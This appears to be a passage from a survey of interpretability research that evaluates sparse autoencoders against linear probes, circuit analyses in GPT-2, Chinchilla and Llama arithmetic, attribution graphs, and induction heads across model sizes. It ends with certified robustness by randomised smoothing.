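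Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to five standard methods improved results. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and measured its performance on a separate test set, first with only the standard methods available and then with SAE classifiers included. This avoided the unfairness of comparing the best of many SAE classifiers with one ordinary probe, since the best of many attempts can look good by luck. With plenty of data, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In a direct comparison with up to half the training labels flipped, SAE classifiers were no better than logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

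On eight datasets with altered test examples, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A single latent scored 0.99 on this task in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active in English and did not respond to the French at all. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would have fitted all its English examples.

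An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE classifiers, which may be due to how it made the comparison. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, instead of using only the last token, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to weight most, and the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%.

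### Readable latents in random networks

Before these tests, the main evidence for SAEs on large models was that people and other language models could describe the latents. Heap and colleagues tested whether such descriptions are good evidence by training SAEs on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the latent.

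The gap in scores between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer, but in the largest Pythia model, scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

The latents in random networks were easy to describe because they tended to fire on one particular word, such as "small" or "tasks". Latents in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range of words, and some, such as one for economic development and business, still matched their descriptions. SAEs do find something in trained networks that random ones lack, but an average readability score does not show it.

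Averaging over latents can also make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents each fire on a particular pair of words, while a small remainder does all the reconstruction and is uninterpretable. If 97,000 of 100,000 latents were word-pair latents, the dictionary would look about 97% interpretable. Weighting each latent by how often it fires gives a more realistic figure.

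Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In the first baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random. The table gives their results for an SAE design called BatchTopK on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The probing column shows how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, they swapped latents between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checked whether the model changed the city's country but not its language.

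| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that random baselines match trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Different baselines come closest to trained SAEs on probing and on editing, and none does well on every metric. Across 30 comparisons on two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing.

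The second baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its latents could move a long way towards real features. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. Nearly every feature is almost at right angles to a random start, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The comparison still counts against the usual scores, because a margin of 0.03 over fixed random directions is far less than most users of SAEs would have assumed.

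The experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because Korznikov and colleagues knew which features the data contained. Of the four designs, only TopK succeeded when all the features were equally common, recovering 99.9% of them. The other three found almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were active in 6% of inputs and others in only a few per million. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Templeton and colleagues had seen the same bias toward common concepts in autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

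TopK did not keep its lead on real activations, where its random baselines also scored close to the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the lead was an artefact of the artificial data. They may be right, but the inference is shaky because they also argue that these scores can't be used to determine whether an SAE has found the true features.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

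The main reply to the negative results is that detection was the wrong test. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can reveal something unexpected. In Smith and colleagues' own project, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training any of the final detectors, which also helped the linear probe. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

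Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes but found that simpler methods could reproduce most of them. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, they used a punctuation latent to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They could have learned the same from an ordinary probe, which was most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Running the probe this way takes more effort than looking up a latent in a public database with ready-made descriptions. An SAE can also break a pattern into several parts, while an ordinary probe gives a single direction.

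Their best result for SAEs came from a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to fire on bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. About a quarter of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Logistic regression also identified many of the suspicious labels.

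Google DeepMind's team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but to keep using them as one tool among several, particularly for investigating puzzling model behaviour. Smith and colleagues also mention signs that SAEs could help audit models and suggest hypotheses about collections of text, but they cite studies in which SAEs did poorly at steering models and removing dangerous knowledge. The case for using SAEs for discovery is plausible but rests mostly on individual examples, and fair comparisons are much harder to run when nobody has specified in advance what there is to find.

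Newer designs may fix some of the known faults. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that the smallest one has to produce a reasonable reconstruction on its own. This discourages a specific latent from absorbing part of a general one. Smith and colleagues think this has reduced absorption substantially, but the design was still among the three that recovered under a tenth of the features in the realistic artificial data. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones did slightly better as classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant.

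### How much of the disappointment comes from size?

SAEs are clearly less complete on larger models. Larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and even a dictionary of 34 million latents had none for some London boroughs that the model could name. This incompleteness probably contributed to the poor results on harmful requests, since a probe lost accuracy when it used the SAE's reconstructions.

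Nobody had shown that SAEs were useful for detection in the one-layer model, so there was no detection success to carry over. Bricken and colleagues wanted latents to fire under conditions a person can describe, to have effects that fit the description, and to account for much of what the layer does. An SAE can meet all three criteria without doing better than a simpler method. Bricken and colleagues also reported that they had looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory.

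The early comparisons on large models also used weak baselines. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4's latents on 61 classification tasks and found that the best single latent beat the best single coordinate of the activation vector. Those coordinates have no special meaning, so the best one is a much weaker baseline than a linear probe, which can use all of them. The baseline in the Anthropic study of SAE classifiers was also weak, because it took the highest value of each coordinate across the text, which works badly for ordinary activations.

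SAEs can also fail on artificial data with only 100 dimensions, if the dictionary is large and some features are much more frequent than others. By the categories used for the other methods, SAEs on production models are a partial explanation, and the belief that they would be useful rested mainly on a weak check. It is uncertain how much of the failure is due to model size, because Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main tests on two models of similar size, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Researchers could test this directly on the Pythia models by comparing SAE classifiers with linear probes at every size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checking whether the gap grows.

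## How much of circuit analysis survives in models with billions of parameters?

Circuit analysis tries to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer by finding the components that carry out a task and working out what each one does. Even a complete dictionary of features would not show this. In a model with 70 billion parameters, researchers could still find important components, but their explanation of what these components compute held fully only for questions in the usual format. Arithmetic in language models is also less tidy than the algorithm researchers recovered from a tiny transformer.

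### Tracing a circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of test sentences, by 3.56 points on average, and the researchers used this gap to measure success. They traced the circuit backwards from the output:

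1. They measured each attention head's direct effect. To do so, they replaced one head's contribution to the model's final vector with its contribution in a sentence about three unrelated names. If the gap shrinks from 3.56 to 2.56, the head had been adding 1 point. Three heads caused large drops.
2. They examined what these three heads do. The heads attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whichever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers.
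3. They looked for heads that influence the name movers, using activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. Four heads turned the name movers' attention away from "John". Repeating the step led to heads that detect the repeated name.

The finished circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Together, these heads find the repeated name, exclude it and output the other one. When the remaining heads were held at their average activations, the circuit preserved 87% of the gap.

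A circuit can perform well and still leave out much of what the model does. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then checked for other omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with only one copy performs perfectly, but removing that copy ruins the circuit and leaves the model unharmed. The circuit and the model stayed close under random removals, but differed by up to 3.09 points, almost the whole original gap, when the researchers searched for the most damaging removals. Even in GPT-2 small, the circuit was therefore a partial explanation. It also left out the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks of ordinary neurons), although the model could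 not do the task without the ones after the first layer.

The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ignoring a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, whereas the share was 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

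### Finding the components in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, which is about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, answers multiple-choice questions. They concentrated on how it matches the right answer to its letter rather than how it knows the answer. Only the 70-billion-parameter version could do the matching. In an artificial test of finding which of four options was the same as a given word, the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters replied with one of the four letters but chose among them at random. Nobody could have worked out this circuit in a smaller Chinchilla first, so the study tests whether the techniques work on a large model but can't show whether an explanation from a small model still holds in a large one.

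To find the components, the researchers computed how much each one directly raised the correct letter's score relative to the average of the four letters. A head that adds 2 points to the correct letter and nothing to the others has a net effect of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect.

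Patching confirmed that the 45 selected components were a good choice. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. When components were patched individually, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. One head in layer 24 had a larger effect when patched than its direct effect, because it mostly works through other heads. It carries information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt, where those heads use it to pick the letter.

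### What the heads compute

The 32 heads fell into rough groups. Some attended to whichever letter was correct, some mostly to one fixed letter, and some to all four letters about equally. Others seemed to amplify information already present. Lieberum and colleagues focused on the heads that attended to the correct letter because these seemed to follow a general rule.

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can draw on, and attends most where the two match best. For these heads, the researchers could reduce the parts of the queries and keys that varied between questions to three dimensions with no loss of performance. The keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the correct answer. But any four points fit in three dimensions, so the compression mainly shows that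 the heads tell four options apart and reveals little about how they recognise each one.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an option's place in a list, such as "second item". They tested this by changing the question format and patching the reduced queries and keys from one question into another.

| Change to the questions | Result |
|---|---|
| None | As good as the full queries and keys |
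| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | Little difference |
| Random capital letters instead of A to D | Only a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers 1 to 4 instead of A to D | Chinchilla did the task badly even without patching, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

The heads seem to use both an option's place in the list and the familiar letters A to D, because random letters worked, but less well. Lieberum and colleagues wrote out the heads' procedure as a short computer program, but they warn that names such as "item number" are only approximately right. The program would poorly predict how the heads handle a question with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

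The techniques for finding components therefore transferred to a very large model, but the explanation of those components was partial. Size may not be the reason, because the explanation of GPT-2 small had a similar gap. When a sentence repeated both names, the heads that suppress "John" also attended to the second "Mary", and the circuit did not account for this. In both models, the explanation was weakest on inputs unlike those used to find it.

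### Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

The most complete explanation of a circuit comes from a much smaller model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later learned a method that worked on new ones, a delay known as grokking.

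The method treats addition as rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Turning by both angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 8 + 6 is indeed 2 on a clock. The transformer does this on several circles that turn at different speeds. For a speed k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It then combines the two numbers using the identity

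cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer c gets a score close to a weighted sum of

cos(w(a + b − c))

over all the speeds, which is highest when c is correct.

A single slow circle would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used the speeds 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

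This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five speeds from the output made the network clearly worse, and removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the GPT-2 circuit, but the network had only one task, and Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models use larger and more numerous circuits. Later researchers also found one-layer transformers that add by a different method, nicknamed the "pizza" algorithm.

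### A helix or a bag of rules?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a similar method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. The task was ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a by a itself together with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

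A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and this is a helix with four circles. The numbers 27 and 37 end in the same digit, so they are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but they differ on the circle with period 100 and along the line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the real activation. Using the first nine principal components of the activations, which are chosen without regard to periods, raised it by 6.1 points. A randomised baseline, a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order, had no such effect.

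The activations at the end of the prompt resembled the helix for the answer, a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotating helices, much as the one-layer transformer rotates its circles. However, they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. The answer's helix also explained less in Llama than in the other two models. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the principal components.

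In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded instead that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. They used activation patching to find a circuit for each of the four basic operations, then examined its neurons. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the arithmetic. Each seemed to follow a simple rule. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, while others responded to properties such as an even first number. Each rule only slightly favours the right answer, but many together can single it out.

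The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had chosen the types of rule after looking at neurons, and they counted a match if the prompts that activated a neuron most strongly overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the rule. The ablations are better evidence. Switching off the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons matched to a particular problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons, including in the 70-billion-parameter model.

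The heuristic and helix accounts partly overlap. A neuron that is active for even numbers can be described as following a simple rule or as responding to the helix's circle with period 2. Similarly, an answer that ends in 3 and lies between 80 and 89 must be 83, whether one calls these facts two heuristics or two parts of a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of the helix periods, and these models preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. The remaining disagreement is whether the rules form one general procedure. The helix evidence supports this for addition, but not for division or multiplication.

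### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of Llama 3.1 8B, shows how such a procedure could consist of simple neurons. It also tests whether the algorithm from the one-layer transformer carries over to a task that seems well suited to it, answering questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Language models represent the months in a circle, so one would expect the model to rotate around it.

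The model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model answered with the full sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases (counting some in which it gave 114 instead), and it never answered with a month. When the answer to the month question was September, the patched model gave 9 or 21, depending on which sum had produced it. The activations for the answer did not form a circle of months until several layers after the addition.

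This changes what the experiments by Engels and colleagues show. They altered models' answers by moving the point for a day or month around its circle. Moving the point changes the day or month the model starts from, so the answer would change regardless of whether the model then rotates or counts.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition largely to 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the answer on that group's circle. Two of the neurons track whether the answer is odd or even, and without them the model tended towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides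 earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one, but both descriptions fit these neurons.

For calendar questions, the modular algorithm looks like an artefact of the small setting. The one-layer transformer had learned only addition modulo 113, whereas Llama had already learned ordinary addition and could reuse it. The general idea of representing numbers on circles did carry over, with periods suited to decimal numbers. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not explain how the model turns 14 into February. The model often fails at this last step. Patching showed that it had computed the right total for many of the month questions it got wrong.

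### Attribution graphs

All these studies began with a task that the researchers had chosen because it was simple. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in 2025, are meant to work on any prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large number of features that are mostly inactive, but it learns to imitate what the model's MLPs do to their input instead of rebuilding activations. A feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
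2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs for one prompt. Keep the attention patterns from the original model fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2.
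4. Discard the features and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers sort them into groups by hand.

When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model without the error terms, the next token stayed the same in about half of a set of moderately difficult cases. With the error terms, the outputs match exactly because the terms make up any difference, so the match is no evidence that the substitute works the same way as the model. To test whether it does, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicts. The effects mostly agreed.

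In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, using 30 million features. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and suppressing them at that point changed how likely the line was to end in that word. The researchers found such signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

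These are detailed findings about a commercial model, and the changes to its answers are good evidence that the features matter. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. This estimate depends on their own judgement of what counts as insight. They also give no comparable figure for a small model, so the estimate does not show whether the method works less well on larger models. Each graph also describes a single prompt, such as the one about Dallas, whereas the formula for modular addition covers every pair of numbers.

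Part of the shortfall comes from fixing the attention patterns, because the graph then shows what information moved between words but not why. In the multiple-choice task, such a graph could show a head copying the letter B but not how the head selected B, the question Lieberum and colleagues found hardest. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

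Follow-up studies from 2026 apply the method to new kinds of models and tasks rather than to larger models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that handles both images and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to an image generator, again with fixed attention and a separate graph for each prompt. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs from a 2-billion-parameter model to judge whether generated code is correct. To keep the tracing manageable, it skips prompts longer than 550 characters, which would exclude most real programming tasks.

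The human work required is also an obstacle, as it was for Chinchilla. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label features and sort them into groups, with useful results on 15 reference graphs from one model. Its grouping ignores each feature's layer and position in the prompt, which human analysts often consider.

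## Which findings from small models held up in large ones?

Some results from small models carried over to large ones. Researchers first found induction heads in two-layer transformers, and have since found them in models with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing, a defence, gives guarantees on ImageNet under the same theorem that covers smaller images. In several of these cases, though, only a narrower version of the original claim held up.

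### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a story mentions "Ottoline Vask" once and "Ottoline" again a page later. The model may never have met this name in training, but it can still predict "Vask" by looking back at the earlier mention. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Vask" now contains the information that "Ottoline" came just before.
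2. At the second "Ottoline", the induction head attends to the position whose record matches, which is "Vask", and raises the score of "Vask" as the next token.

An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, because the second step needs the result of the first.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, including one with 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, a test that works on a model of any size. Every model with more than one layer had induction heads.

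They also proposed something much bolder, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

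| Models | That induction heads contribute | That they contribute the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention heads only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with ordinary neurons | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence came mainly from switching off attention heads. Without their induction heads, small attention-only models lost almost all their in-context learning. In another experiment, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, and one-layer models then showed the same improvement. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the argument there relied on timing and on the resemblance between small and large models, and other mechanisms could have formed at the same time.

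Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, provided causal evidence for models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether four letters followed a repeating pattern such as X H X H. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B was right 91.3% of the time. Switching off the 1% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Switching off random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%.

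It is less clear how many heads do the copying. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds induction circuits of only 3 to 11 heads in models from 124 million to about 1 billion parameters, and the number does not grow steadily with model size. But in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five clearly identifiable induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's gain from copying. Removing the whole group of connected heads around them eliminated virtually all of the gain. This second result held in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although in the larger ones the group could include more than half of a layer's heads. Larger models may also have more ways to compensate for lost heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters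 to chance on artificial sequences, but a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance.

### Do they explain learning from examples?

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean a model's ability to handle a new case after seeing several worked examples, rather than a falling loss. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that it depended mainly on a different kind of head.

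Function vector heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the capital". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's activation over many prompts for one task, then inserted the average into a prompt whose example answers they had shuffled. If this made the right answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. Some heads scored highly on both tests, so when they switched off heads of one kind, they left on any that ranked in the top 2% for the other.

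In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads did far more, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind did about the same damage, so testing that model alone would have been misleading about the larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement with earlier work to the choice of measure, since induction heads do affect the gap in loss between early and late tokens.

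Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads when they turned off induction heads, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But they also tried leaving the induction heads on and blocking them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy on the letter task still fell to 65.3%, so copying probably does matter for tasks like this, where finding a similar example and repeating its label is a good strategy.

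*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that switching off a head in a finished model cannot show whether the head's formation produced the ability. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, intervened during training instead. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on tokens it could have predicted by continuing a repeated pair (31.7% of all tokens). After 5,000 training steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%.

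The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt shared the question's answer, it outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. It still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind. Even so, this is good evidence that models can learn from examples without first developing strong copying.

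Whether a model copies from its prompt or applies the rules in it depends on more than the model's size. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models prompts that defined endings for made-up words. One prompt defined "-or" as big, "-um" as one and "-nak" as many, and included the example "big one zud = zud-or-um". The models then had to give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Six models strongly preferred the copy and eight the correct form. Pythia-12B was one of the six, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters applied the rule.

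The amount of training also mattered. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the requested word became more influential than the nearest example only between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, and accuracy passed chance at around 1.5 trillion. Both changes came long after induction heads form. A small model trained briefly can therefore fail to show a change of mechanism that happens later in training, even if its size makes no difference.

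### The same circuit at several sizes

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested more directly whether circuits persist. They followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all from the Pythia family, which shares an architecture and training data. In larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance.

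The four tasks were the "Mary and John" task from the GPT-2 small study, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each stage of training, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

The researchers worked out the algorithm that the 160-million-parameter model uses for the "Mary and John" task, then measured how much each step mattered in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. A score of 100% would mean that all the influence on a step came from the heads that the algorithm assigns to it. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer, and they stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

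The types of head and how they work together mostly carried over to larger models, but the individual heads were less stable. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, while others took over the job. A list of particular heads would therefore have gone out of date even within one model. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The types of head varied somewhat too. The smallest working circuit lacked the heads that detect duplicate names, and heads that suppress repeated words helped the Pythia models although they had hurt GPT-2 small.

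This is the best evidence that a circuit explanation can hold across model sizes, but the range of sizes is modest and the tasks are easy. The tasks had to be easy because circuits can be compared only if the small models can do the task too. Even so, the 70-million-parameter model failed to learn the one about Mary and John. The requirement also rules out abilities such as Chinchilla's letter matching, which its smaller versions lacked. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions, would show different trends.

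### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Others had introduced the technique with looser guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that the classifier gives the leading answer on a noisy copy. With two classes, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

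R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that separates the lowest fraction p of a normal distribution from the rest. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would be easiest to fool among all those that are right on a fraction p of the noisy copies. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, the boundary is 0.64 away from the image. If an attacker moves the image 0.5 towards it, about 61% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side. At 0.64 the share falls to 50%, and beyond that the majority can flip. Every other classifier with the same p is at least as hard to fool in that direction.

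Earlier certified defences depended on the network's internals. Some used an exact search for a harmful change, which had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Others bounded the activations that an altered image could produce, layer by layer. Neither approach had worked on a network capable of classifying ImageNet. Smoothing requires only the classifier's outputs, and its theorem holds for any classifier. Larger images also help, because the object in them stays recognisable under more noise.

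The guarantee does have a practical cost. Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They also had to train the classifier on noisy images, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. Their results on 500 ImageNet images were:

| Guaranteed radius | Correct with guarantee | Correct on unaltered images |
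|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in the usual attack tests. Altering all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture by 4/255, the RobustBench limit, produces a change of length about 6.1. If every number changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to about a third of 1/255 per number. The theorem still holds on ImageNet, but it certifies only limited protection there.

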